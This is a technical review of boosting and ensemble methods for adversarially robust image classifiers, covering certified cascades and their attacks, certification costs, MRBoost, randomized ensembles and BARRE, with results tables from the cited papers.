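As in the 2019 procedure, the algorithm runs α-Boost on perturbed copies of the examples and counts ordinary errors. Robust realizability means that some classifier in the class is correct on all the copies, so an ordinary learner can now serve as the weak learner. After 112·ln(M) rounds on M copies, the vote has zero robust error on the examples, as an RERM's classifier would.

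An outer run of α-Boost then uses these votes in place of the RERM in the 2019 procedure. The two loops together make

O( (log n + log|U|)² + log(1/δ) )

calls to the ordinary learner, where |U| is the largest number of perturbations of any example. For scale, a single run on ten million copies (10,000 examples with 1,000 perturbations each) takes 1,806 rounds, and doubling the number of perturbations adds only 78. The amount of training data does not depend on |U| at all. It is of order d·d*²·log²(d*)/ε apart from further logarithms, where d and d* now describe the classifiers that the ordinary learner can return.

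For certain perturbation sets, any method that has only an ordinary learner must call it at least order log|U| times. The number of calls need not depend on |U| if the method has an online learner, which makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, even one an adversary chooses.

In practice, storing the weights is a bigger obstacle than the number of calls. The booster needs a weight for every perturbed copy, and the 784-pixel image above has more than 10^374 copies. A general shortcut is unlikely to exist. The 2020 work cites a result by Bubeck and others that, under plausible assumptions, some problems are efficiently learnable without an adversary but computationally intractable with one.

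The new bagging results reduce the data this approach needs by a factor of about d*. Montasser notes that bagging can use any substitute for an RERM that earlier reductions provide. The votes in the inner loop each have on the order of d* members, and such votes form a class with VC dimension of order d·d*·log d*. Bagging them would therefore need on the order of d·d*·log(d*)/ε examples.

### What bagging and boosting require of the learner

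The table below compares the methods for robustly realizable problems. Its data column omits the dependence on δ and some logarithmic factors, and m₀ is the number of examples a weakly robust learner needs per call.

| Method | Learner it calls | Order of the number of calls | Runs in parallel | Order of the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-Boost with robust errors | Weakly robust learner | log n | No | m₀/ε |
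| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | Exact RERM | n^d | No | d·d*/ε |
| Montasser, 2026 | Exact RERM | d* + log(1/δ) | Yes | d/ε |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, random subsets | Exact RERM | n·(d* + log(n/δ)) | Yes | d/ε |
| Montasser and colleagues, 2020 | Ordinary learner | (log n + log\|U\|)² + log(1/δ) | No | d·d*²·log²(d*)/ε |

The models in a bagged vote don't depend on one another, so they can all train at the same time. In boosting, each round needs the weights from the previous one. If one training run takes a day, the 443 rounds of α-Boost for 10,000 examples take over a year, however many machines are used, while a bagged vote of 443 models takes a day on 443 machines. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a proof by Karbasi and Larsen that substantially reducing the number of successive rounds in black-box boosting can require exponentially more calls to the weak learner.

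However, bagging requires a much better learner. Both proofs rely on each voter being right on the entire perturbation set of every example it trained on. Suppose instead that each voter's robust error rate on its training examples is up to η above the lowest possible. Carrying this excess error through Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic proof replaces R* with R* + η in the bound, so an RERM that is off by 1% adds about one percentage point of robust error. But η includes errors at every z in U(x), even those that no attack has found, and whether adversarial training keeps it small is an empirical question. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest bagging adversarially trained networks, but they report no experiments.

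With a weakly robust learner, η can be as high as 40%, which makes the bound useless. The vote itself can also fail, as Kearns's counterexample shows for ordinary errors. If the learner does poorly on dark photographs in nearly every random subsample, and the same perturbations fool most of the voters, the vote is vulnerable on those photographs too. α-Boost would raise their weight until the learner had to handle them.

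A barely robust learner can have a robust error of 90% even on its own training examples. Resampling from the same distribution does not change that, so the learner needs the filtering in β-RoBoost instead.

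## Can a cascade of certified neural networks be trusted?

A cascade can be trusted on average if its networks meet the conditions of the β-RoBoost theorem. An attack may still change its answer on a particular input, even when the network that gave the answer has a valid certificate for that input. In 2022, researchers used this weakness to attack a set of published cascades, and on handwritten digits they changed most of the answers that the cascades' builders had counted as certified.

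### What a certificate costs

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer does not change within a stated radius of an input, but not that the answer is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a network is confidently wrong on an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding exactly whether such a network's answer is stable is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network. Practical methods issue valid certificates but sometimes fail to certify an answer that is stable.

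*Convex relaxation* bounds the network's outputs over the whole ball of perturbed inputs at once. For each ReLU unit, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the unit's input. If the bounds are −1 and 3, it replaces the unit's graph with the triangle whose corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). The triangle contains every true output but also some impossible ones, such as an output of 0.75 for an input of 0. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case that the triangles allow, the method certifies the answer. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, compute this worst case with a second network derived from the first. The time and memory this takes grow with the square of the number of hidden units, and on a single layer the calculation ran out of memory at about 50,000 units. For training, they replaced the exact calculation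 with a random estimate whose time and memory grow only linearly. One pass through CIFAR-10 with their largest network then took 28 minutes.

*Randomized smoothing* replaces a network with a new classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability p above one half, the new classifier's answer is stable within the straight-line distance

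σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.64 requires p = 90%, and twice that radius requires 99.5%. The method works for any network, but p has to be estimated by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, cite a cost of up to 100,000 runs of the network and about 110 seconds for one ImageNet image, or over 1,500 hours on one graphics card for 50,000 images. The network usually needs training on noisy images too. Without it, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), certified accuracy drops sharply.

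The certificates that need the least computation come from networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how far the scores can move per unit of change in the input. For straight-line distance, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L, so one run of the network is enough. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to a billion parameters, but the certified share of the data remains modest. In the paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison, an older design called AOL has the best result at a radius of 108/255. It classifies 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 49.0% are both classified correctly and certified at that radius.

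### The two checks in β-RoBoost

β-RoBoost needs certificates at radius 2γ to filter the training data, and at radius γ on every input that the finished cascade receives. In the earlier example with thirty classifiers, the booster drew about two million training examples. At 110 seconds each, checking all of them against just one network would take about seven years on one graphics card. An input that reached the end of the cascade would take 55 minutes. If each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chances for thirty of them could add up to 3%.

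Park and colleagues reduce the computation by training a second network to predict p from a single run. They then subtract a safety margin set using held-out images. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of what sampling achieves. But the guarantee covers inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the held-out images, and an adversary chooses z deliberately. The method could therefore help with filtering, where the examples are unaltered, but it cannot safely replace the check at test time.

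Missing certificates do less harm. The β-RoBoost proof still works if β is defined as the share of examples that get a certificate at 2γ and the certification method meets one extra condition. Whenever the method certifies a network at 2γ around x, it must also certify that network at γ around every z within γ of x. Otherwise the booster could discard x as covered, and the cascade could still abstain on z. Lipschitz certificates meet this condition, because moving the input by γ reduces the certified radius by at most γ. Convex relaxation computes new bounds around z, so each version of it would need its own proof that it meets the condition.

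Blum and colleagues argue that any efficient robust learner will need efficient certification. Without it, they write, "we can't even compute the robust loss, so how can we even learn." This is convincing as a point about knowing whether a learner has succeeded, because attacks can reveal a classifier's failures but ruling them out takes a proof.

As a claim about learning, this is closer to a conjecture. A procedure can reduce a quantity without being able to compute it, as adversarial training often does. Brau and colleagues also stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, since a network can be hard to fool even if no one can prove it. The NP-completeness result does not settle the question either, because it concerns arbitrary ReLU networks, and a learner can be designed to return only networks that are easy to certify.

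### The cascade of 2018

Wong and colleagues built cascades of certified networks four years before β-RoBoost. They had found that training for certified robustness drove many of a network's weights to zero, which left much of its capacity unused. So they trained a network, removed the training examples on which it had a certificate, trained another network on the rest, and repeated. On a new input, the cascade returns the answer of the first network that has a certificate there. If no network has one, the cascade reports that there is no certificate.

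This method is almost β-RoBoost, and it also ignores labels when filtering. The main difference is that Wong and colleagues removed examples certified at γ, whereas β-RoBoost requires certification at 2γ.

They counted a test image as robust if the first network with a certificate gave the right label, and the gains were large by that count. The percentages below are upper bounds on the robust error for perturbations that change each pixel by at most the stated radius (pixel values run from 0 to 1).

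| Dataset and network | Radius | Robust error, one network | Robust error, cascade | Natural error, one network | Natural error, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 4.99% | 3.13% | 1.37% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 43.10% | 33.64% | 14.87% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 2/255 | 46.11% | 36.41% | 31.72% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 78.22% | 70.95% | 71.33% | 70.77% |

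The previous best bounds had been 5.8% for MNIST at 0.1 and 80% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from better single networks. Cascading helped most on MNIST with straight-line distance and a radius of 1.58, where the bound fell from 56.48% to 24.42%. The natural error rose in most cases, which Wong and colleagues expected because a cascade pushes the natural and robust errors towards each other.

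The robust errors for the cascades are now only of historical interest, because the count behind them was wrong.

### How the certificate fails on one input

In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when the certificates of all its networks are true. Their counterexample uses only two networks and can be drawn on a line.

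Let γ = 1, and let x = 0.5 have the correct label +. Network 1 answers − below 1 and + from 1 upwards. Network 2 answers + above −2. At x, network 1 wrongly answers −, but its boundary is 0.5 away, so it has no certificate and the cascade moves on to network 2. Network 2 answers + and is constant from −0.5 to 1.5, so it has a certificate. The cascade therefore returns the right answer, apparently certified at radius 1.

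Now the adversary moves the input to x′ = −0.3, a distance of 0.8. Network 1 still outputs −, and its boundary is 1.3 away, so it has a certificate at x′. Because Network 1 comes first in the cascade, the cascade outputs −.

Network 2 would still have returned + at x′, as its certificate guaranteed. But that certificate covers only network 2's own output, so it does not rule out an earlier network returning a label first.

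This can happen only if network 1 is already wrong on the unaltered x, because a network with a certificate at x′ gives the same answer at x.

Filtering at γ also allows the failure that the doubled radius is meant to prevent. If network 1 classifies x correctly but is certified there only at radius γ, the adversary can move the input towards the network's decision boundary until the certificate disappears. The input then passes to a later network, which was trained only on the leftover examples and may misclassify it.

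### The attack on real networks

Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack and tried it on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had released. The attack picks a network that misclassifies the original image, then searches the ball around the image for a point where that network has a certificate and no earlier network does. When no network has a certificate, these cascades use the last network's answer, so the attack also looks for points where that answer is used and is wrong.

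The table gives six of their fifteen results. The fourth column is the share of test images that the cascade classified correctly with a supposed certificate, and the fifth is the share of those images on which the attack succeeded.

| Dataset and distance | Radius | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, supposed certified accuracy | Successfully attacked | Cascade, accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
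| MNIST, largest pixel change | 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, largest pixel change | 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, largest pixel change | 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, largest pixel change | 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |
| MNIST, straight line | 1.58 | 43.96% | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, straight line | 36/255 | 51.65% | 58.65% | 3.41% | 56.68% |

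The best-known figures in the abstract come from the first row, where the cascade's certificates implied an accuracy of 97% (96.33% in the detailed results) but its accuracy under attack was 11%. The result in the second row is slightly worse. To save time, the attack used the networks' scores to estimate roughly where certificates would appear. When Mangal and colleagues used the real certificates to attack the cascade in the second row, accuracy fell further, to 4.93%, but each batch of 32 images took over four minutes instead of about four seconds.

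The damage on CIFAR-10 is much smaller. The accuracy left is higher than the certified accuracy of the best single network for all seven cascades on CIFAR-10. It is lower for seven of the fifteen cascades overall, all on MNIST, so Mangal and colleagues' own results do not support their statement that it is "almost always lower".

As *LiST* (2026) explains, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a cascade's accuracy under attack is below the certified accuracy of one of its own networks, the cascade must be less robust than that network. This is true of most of the MNIST cascades. On CIFAR-10, the cascades may be more robust than the best single network, or a stronger attack may show that they are not.

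Mistakes by the first network explain very little of the collapse on MNIST. In the first row's cascade, the first network appears to be the best, and it is wrong on only about 1% of unaltered images. Yet the attack succeeded on about 85% of all test images. For nearly all of these, the first network was right on the unaltered image, so the adversary must have removed its certificate and reached a later network or the fallback. The later networks are poor even on unaltered images. When Mangal and colleagues let all six networks vote equally, they got only 61.68% of unaltered images right.

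So most of the MNIST failures depend on filtering at γ. They could not have happened on images for which the first network had a certificate at 2γ, if that certificate guaranteed certificates at γ for nearby images. The failures illustrate the earlier result that stability at γ is not enough. These experiments do not test whether cascades filtered at 2γ would do well on the same data.

### Does the β-RoBoost proof survive?

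Mangal and colleagues list the cascade of Blum and colleagues among those with unsound certificates, which is a fair warning to anyone who would certify single answers this way. The theorem, however, bounds only the average robust error, and its proof still holds because it never assumes that the certificate of whichever network answers also applies to the cascade.

In the example on the line, network 1 misclassifies the unaltered x, so x already counts as an error in the proof, as does every example that a network misclassifies in its own round. Filtering at 2γ rules out the other kind of failure, in which the adversary gets past a network that covers x.

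In the earlier example of boosting from 10% to 90%, the theorem implies that an adversary can cause an error on at most about 9.2% of examples. It doesn't identify those examples, so someone who receives an answer from the cascade can't tell whether their input is one of them. By contrast, a certificate for a single network applies to a particular input, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right.

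The average guarantee is also weak when natural error is high. The bound contains the term ε′/β, where ε′ is the limit on each network's natural error, so the bound cannot be lower than ε′. The AOL network misclassifies 28.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem could not guarantee a robust error below 28.4% for a cascade of networks like it. The bound would probably be much higher, because β is below 1 and the leftover images are likely to be harder.

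### Certifying the whole ensemble

An additional check can give the cascade a valid certificate for a single input. Suppose the certificates meet the extra condition above, network t has a certificate at 2γ around x for the label y, and every earlier network also outputs y at x, with or without a certificate. Then the cascade outputs y everywhere within γ of x. At any such point z, the extra condition ensures that network t still has a certificate at γ for y. If an earlier network has a certificate at z, its output there matches its output at x, which is y. In the example on the line, the check fails, as it should, because network 1 outputs − at x.

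The check reduces coverage only slightly. If it fails to certify the right label on an unaltered example, either no network covers the example or some network misclassifies it in its own round, and both cases are already counted as errors in the β-RoBoost proof. In the 9.2% example, at least 90.8% of unaltered inputs would therefore get a valid certificate for the right answer. An adversary could still alter an input so that the check fails, but the user would then know that the answer has no certificate.

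Mangal and colleagues propose a vote instead. Their rule certifies the winning label if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one other label. This is sound because only the networks without certificates can change their answers within γ of the input, and even if they all switched to the same other label, that label would still have fewer votes than the winner.

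As with α-Boost, the vote works only if the networks' reliable regions overlap. In the cascade from the first row of the table, each later network had trained only on images that the earlier ones failed to certify, so these regions hardly overlapped. An equal vote certified the right answer on 0.01% of test images. When Mangal and colleagues learned the voting weights from data, the first network received 99.6% of the weight, so the other networks could not change the result.

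They also trained three networks independently on all the data, and this time the reliable regions overlapped too much. The vote's certified accuracy was 95.56% on MNIST at radius 0.1, compared with 95.61% for the best single network, and 43.48% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 46.43%.

Mangal and colleagues leave it to future work to find a training method that produces the right amount of overlap. α-Boost is an obvious candidate because later networks still train on the examples that earlier ones handle. However, the best single CIFAR-10 network in the table has a certified accuracy of 52.65%, which is only just above α-Boost's threshold of one half even before any reweighting.

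## How robust are boosted ensembles of neural networks when attacked?

Boosted ensembles resist attack somewhat better than a single copy of the network they are built from. On CIFAR-10 the gain is usually two to five percentage points of robust accuracy. Much of that gain disappears when the ensemble is compared with a larger single network that takes as much computation to run. The top entries on the public leaderboard have been single networks, and they rank highest mainly because of better training data.

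These figures come from attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD), not from certificates, so they are only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. An ensemble may score well just because the attack is poorly suited to it. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10 and let the adversary change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

### Why early ensembles looked stronger than they were

Voting cannot correct an error that most of an ensemble's members make, and neural networks share many of their adversarial examples. Abernethy and colleagues cite work by He and others (2017), which found that ensembles of weak defences are not strong. Other groups then trained the members together, with a penalty that pushed them to disagree. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tramèr and others broke several of these defences in 2020.

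Many early tests also used attacks that did not match the combined predictor. One defence from 2018 resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classifying it, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its builders attacked a small fixed set of these combinations, and the network still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got past the defence by optimizing the perturbation for the whole distribution of combinations. An attacker can do this without trying every combination, by drawing a few at random for each step and following their average gradient.

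### Five small networks against one deep one

Abernethy and colleagues tested their multiclass boosting method by replacing one deep network with five smaller ones. In their theory the classifiers vote, but their program adds up the networks' scores for each class. At each stage, they train a new network to lower the loss of the running sum on perturbed images.

When an adversary changes x to z, the scores of all the networks change. To save memory and time, the program makes an approximation during training by keeping the earlier networks' scores at their values for the unaltered x. The adversary in training therefore attacks only the newest network, while an adversary at test time can attack the sum of all the networks.

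The table gives robust accuracies under PGD with 20 steps and ten random restarts. The single network has 110 layers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. The ensemble members have 12 or 18 layers for MNIST and 20 or 32 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Radius | One deep network | Five networks, smaller size | Five networks, larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
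| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 35.4% | 31.2% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 11% | 12.2% | 14% |

The ensemble does better than the single network in each case only when its members are the larger networks, although Abernethy and colleagues report the advantage without this condition. On CIFAR-10, five 20-layer networks have 100 layers in total, slightly fewer than the single network, and do worse than it at three of the four radii tested. Five 32-layer networks have 160 layers in total and do better at all four. The ensemble's advantage may therefore come from its size. Abernethy and colleagues concede that their best ensemble is a bit larger than the single network on CIFAR-10 and significantly larger on ImageNet.

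The stronger result is that the ensembles reached these accuracies in a fraction of the time it took to adversarially train the deep network. By then, though, other groups had published faster ways to train a single robust network. Abernethy and colleagues suggest using those methods to train the members of a boosted ensemble, but leave this to future work.

They also compared certified accuracies, which do not depend on the strength of an attack. On CIFAR-10, with randomized smoothing and straight-line distance, an ensemble of five 32-layer networks reached 57.4% at radius 0.5, against 58% for a 110-layer network, and 39.1% against 38% at radius 1. Over nine radii, the ensemble was at most 2.1 points ahead and at most 0.6 points behind. By this measure, boosting gave roughly the same robustness with less training.

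### MRBoost and the worst margin

Zhang and colleagues start from the margin of a vote. At an input z with correct label y, the margin is the share of the vote for y minus the largest share for any other label. It is positive exactly when the vote is right. Their method, MRBoost, looks for the voting weights Q that make the worst margin as large as possible:

maximize over Q: min { margin(Q, z, y) : (x, y) in the training set, z in U(x) }.

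If this minimum is positive, the vote has zero robust error on the training set.

The corresponding weak-learning condition puts weights on triples of a perturbed input z, its correct label y and a wrong label y′. Whatever the weights are, some classifier h in the class must satisfy

Pr[ h(z) = y ] ≥ Pr[ h(z) = y′ ] + τ

for a fixed τ > 0. With two labels, h must be right with probability at least (1 + τ)/2, which is the ordinary weak-learning condition applied to perturbed copies of the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the best vote to have zero robust error on the training set.

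This condition is milder than the one Abernethy and colleagues use, which counts a classifier as correct on an example only if it is right on the whole perturbation set. The three voters described earlier, which each fail at a different perturbation of x, meet the milder condition because an equal vote has a margin of at least 1/3 at every perturbation. They don't meet the stricter one because none of them is right on the whole set.

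Zhang and colleagues call their framework optimal because no boosting framework that uses weighted votes can succeed under a weaker condition. The result doesn't cover cascades, which can succeed where every weighted vote fails, as in the earlier example of three classifiers that are each reliable on a different third of the data.

The theoretical algorithm keeps a weight for every perturbed copy. In each round, it raises the weights of copies that earlier classifiers misclassified, then searches for the classifier with the lowest weighted error. After T rounds on inputs with d values each, the worst margin is within order d/√T of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the bound is uninformative until about nine million rounds.

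The proof appears to need another assumption, because it measures the perturbation set by volume and isolated points have no volume. If every classifier is wrong at the same single point of U(x), the error will have no effect on weights spread over the whole set.

The version for neural networks departs from this theory in several ways:

- It runs for five rounds.
- It draws training images with equal probability, so difficult images gain no weight.
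- For each image it uses a single perturbation, which PGD finds by attacking all the networks so far together, including the new one.
- It averages the networks' scores instead of counting their votes.
- It replaces the yes-or-no margin with a smooth loss that rewards a high score for the correct label and low scores for the others.

What remains is close to ordinary adversarial training, except that the perturbations target the ensemble.

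### MRBoost against larger networks

Zhang and colleagues compared five boosted copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly as a single model and with a 152-layer network. All three models have 56 to 58 million parameters. The researchers also ran the algorithm of Abernethy and colleagues, under the name RobBoost, without the approximation described above. They measured robust accuracy against PGD with 20 steps.

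| Predictor | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18 networks, trained jointly | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One 152-layer network | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| RobBoost, two networks | 85.60% | 50.13% |
| RobBoost, five networks | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| MRBoost, one network | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| MRBoost, five networks | 86.16% | 54.42% |

MRBoost beats the better of the two larger models by 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 3.5 points of natural accuracy. Some of the lead in robust accuracy probably comes from the new loss, because the larger models were trained with the usual one. In a separate test on a single ResNet-18, switching to the new loss raised robust accuracy from 50.95% to 51.86%.

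A bigger concern is that Zhang and colleagues tested the ensembles only with 20-step PGD. They tested some wide single networks with AutoAttack as well, a fixed suite of four attacks that is the usual standard in the field. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 53.75% under 100-step PGD to 50.13% under AutoAttack, and that of a network trained with the GAIR method fell from 58.97% to 44.04%. Even the smaller drop, 3.6 points, is larger than MRBoost's lead of 2.1 points, so a stronger attack could change the ranking.

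Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, retrained MRBoost with several kinds of network and counted the arithmetic operations needed to classify one image. Their figures allow two comparisons at nearly equal cost:

| Predictor | Operations per image | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRBoost, four ResNet-20 networks | 324 million | 76.96% | 46.34% |
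| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.01% | 46.22% |
| MRBoost, four MobileNetV1 networks | 1.2 billion | 80.14% | 49.36% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% |

The ensembles lead by 0.1 and 0.6 points in robust accuracy but trail in natural accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that larger single networks make this kind of boosting obsolete when a classifier must be robust and run with little compute, and their figures support this. The results of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with that conclusion, because they enlarged a network by adding copies or layers, while Dbouk and Shanbhag switched to a different design. Boosting may beat a deeper version of the same network and still gain almost nothing over a better design that uses the same compute.

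### Choosing one network at random

An ensemble does not have to run all its members on every input. If it picks one at random each time, an answer costs no more than it would from a single network. The adversary is assumed to know all the networks and their probabilities, but not which network will answer. If network hᵢ answers with probability αᵢ, the robust error is

the average over (x, y) of max { sum of αᵢ over all i with hᵢ(z) ≠ y : z in U(x) }.

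Montasser's analysis of bagging bounds a quantity of the same form.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot and colleagues prove that, in their model of the adversary, a suitable random mixture of classifiers is more robust than a single classifier. In their illustration, an adversary can successfully attack eight points when facing the original classifier. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which stops five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. Choosing between the old and new classifiers with equal probability lowers the average number of successful attacks to 6.5.

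The practical method, boosted adversarial training, uses two networks. The first gets ordinary adversarial training. The second trains on adversarial examples generated against the first, but its training does not protect it against perturbations aimed at itself.

Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in the attack that Pinot and colleagues had used to test this defence. The attack averaged the raw scores of the two networks, so a network with very large scores could dominate the average. A random choice between two networks corresponds instead to an average of their output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues attacked that average, using a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10:

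| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble, unaltered images | 79.08% |
| Ensemble, original attack | 60.72% |
| Ensemble, corrected attack | 37.37% |
| One adversarially trained network, PGD | 45.08% |

Under the corrected attack, the ensemble is almost eight points less robust than a single adversarially trained network of the same design.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag independently reached a similar conclusion for five network designs. They also proved that PGD can fail against a randomized ensemble even when every member is linear. Suppose the adversary can move an input by a distance of up to 1, network 1 fails if the input moves 0.9 north, and network 2 fails if it moves 0.9 east. The average loss is highest to the north-east, so PGD moves the input that way. But a step of length 1 in that direction moves it only 0.71 north and 0.71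 east, which fools neither network. A step due north would fool network 1 and so succeed half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that provably avoids this failure for linear classifiers, and used it to test the neural networks.

### When randomization helps

In their 2023 work, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a random choice between two networks is more robust than either network alone. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two robust errors. Let D be the share of examples on which the adversary can fool either network, but never both with the same perturbation. A random choice helps exactly when

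D > |R₁ − R₂|.

The best choice is then a fair coin, with robust error

(R₁ + R₂ − D)/2.

When a fair coin picks the network, the adversary always succeeds on an example if one perturbation fools both networks. It succeeds half the time if only one network can be fooled, or if both can be fooled but only by different perturbations. The examples in D are of this last kind. The average (R₁ + R₂)/2 counts them in full, so the formula subtracts D/2.

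The formula shows that the original test of boosted adversarial training must have been wrong. Dbouk and Shanbhag take the second network in that method to have no robustness, so R₂ = 1. D cannot be larger than R₁, so the robust error is at least one half when each network is chosen with equal probability. The first network alone has a robust error of about 55%. The robust accuracy of the pair is therefore at most 50% whatever the probabilities, below the 60.72% measured with the original attack.

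Dbouk and Shanbhag prove limits on the robust error of an ensemble that picks one of M networks at random for each prediction. If the networks have robust errors R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ R_M, the ensemble's robust error is at least the smallest of R₁, R₂/2, R₃/3, …, R_M/M and at most R_M, whatever the probability of picking each network. Ensembles that average their members' scores have no such upper limit, even if every member is robust.

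### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag built the boosting algorithm BARRE from these results. It trains the first network with ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts from the parameters of the previous one and trains on perturbations that attack the current random ensemble, including the new network. Including the new network in the attack keeps its own robust error low, whereas the robust error of Pinot and colleagues' second network was not low. Every few passes through the data, the algorithm recalculates the best probabilities for choosing each network.

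Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with a single network and with a random choice among networks that were each adversarially trained from a different random start. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC. All three methods use the same amount of computation to classify an image.

| Network | Members in each ensemble | One network | Independent training | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
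| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

BARRE is 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points more robust than a single network, but an ensemble of independently trained networks already gains 2.7 to 3.8 points, and boosting adds only 0.3 to 1.6 more. With four ResNet-18 networks, BARRE is almost exactly as robust as MRBoost (52.13% against 52.15%) and uses a quarter of the operations per image. Training and storage requirements still grow with the number of networks.

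These gains are far below what the theory allows. Four ResNet-18 networks that each had a robust error of 51.3% could have a combined error as low as 12.8% if their failures never overlapped, but BARRE's error was 47.9%.

The formula for two networks gives a rough estimate of how much their failures overlap. With two ResNet-18 networks, BARRE reached a robust accuracy of 50.51%. If both networks were as robust as the first, D was only 3.6%, so on nearly every image where the adversary could fool each network separately, a single perturbation could fool both. This was despite the second network having been trained against attacks on the pair.

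A randomized ensemble also offers less protection against an adversary who can try more than once. If the ensemble picks one of four networks with equal probability for each attempt, and a perturbation fools two of them, a single attempt succeeds half the time, and at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time.

### What leads the leaderboard

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Blum and colleagues cited in 2022, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The best figures then were about 66% for CIFAR-10 and 38% for ImageNet. *Auto-ART* (2026), which uses leaderboard data from March 2026, lists a single WideResNet-70-16, a wide 70-layer network, with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 66.10% under attack and 88.74% on unaltered images.

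Later entries reached higher robust accuracy. A copy of the CIFAR-10 table from about 2024 appears in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The top two entries in this copy have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69% and natural accuracies of about 93%. Both are single networks trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The third entry, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with an accurate one but doesn't use boosting.

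The entries at 66.10% and 70.69% use the same architecture, so the 4.6-point difference must come from training. The later entry's paper is titled *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, so the likely cause is a better diffusion model, the type of image generator that produced the synthetic data. A redesigned network then added the last 0.4 points with the same number of synthetic images.

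The 71.07% is probably not the record in 2026, because the copy may predate some entries from 2024, but it is unlikely to be many years out of date. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list, none from after 2024. The 38% for ImageNet dates from 2022 and may no longer be the record.

Better data and boosting can be combined, and an ensemble of the leading networks might do better still. The MRBoost and BARRE results come from ensembles of much weaker networks, with robust accuracies around 50% or less, so they do not show how much boosting would add to networks with a robust accuracy of 71%.

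### How far to trust the standard attack

The reliability of a leaderboard's robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticize RobustBench in *Adversarial Frontiers* for relying on one fixed suite of attacks at one radius, without measuring how much further a better attack would lower the accuracy. They use attacks that search for the smallest perturbation of each image that makes the network misclassify it. One run then gives the robust accuracy at every radius, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each.

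They built new suites from a pool of such attacks, using 17 robust networks to choose the combination and 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test it. Each suite is compared with the best result that any attack in the pool finds for each image. A suite scores 100% if it removes as much robust accuracy as those best results do, across all radii combined.

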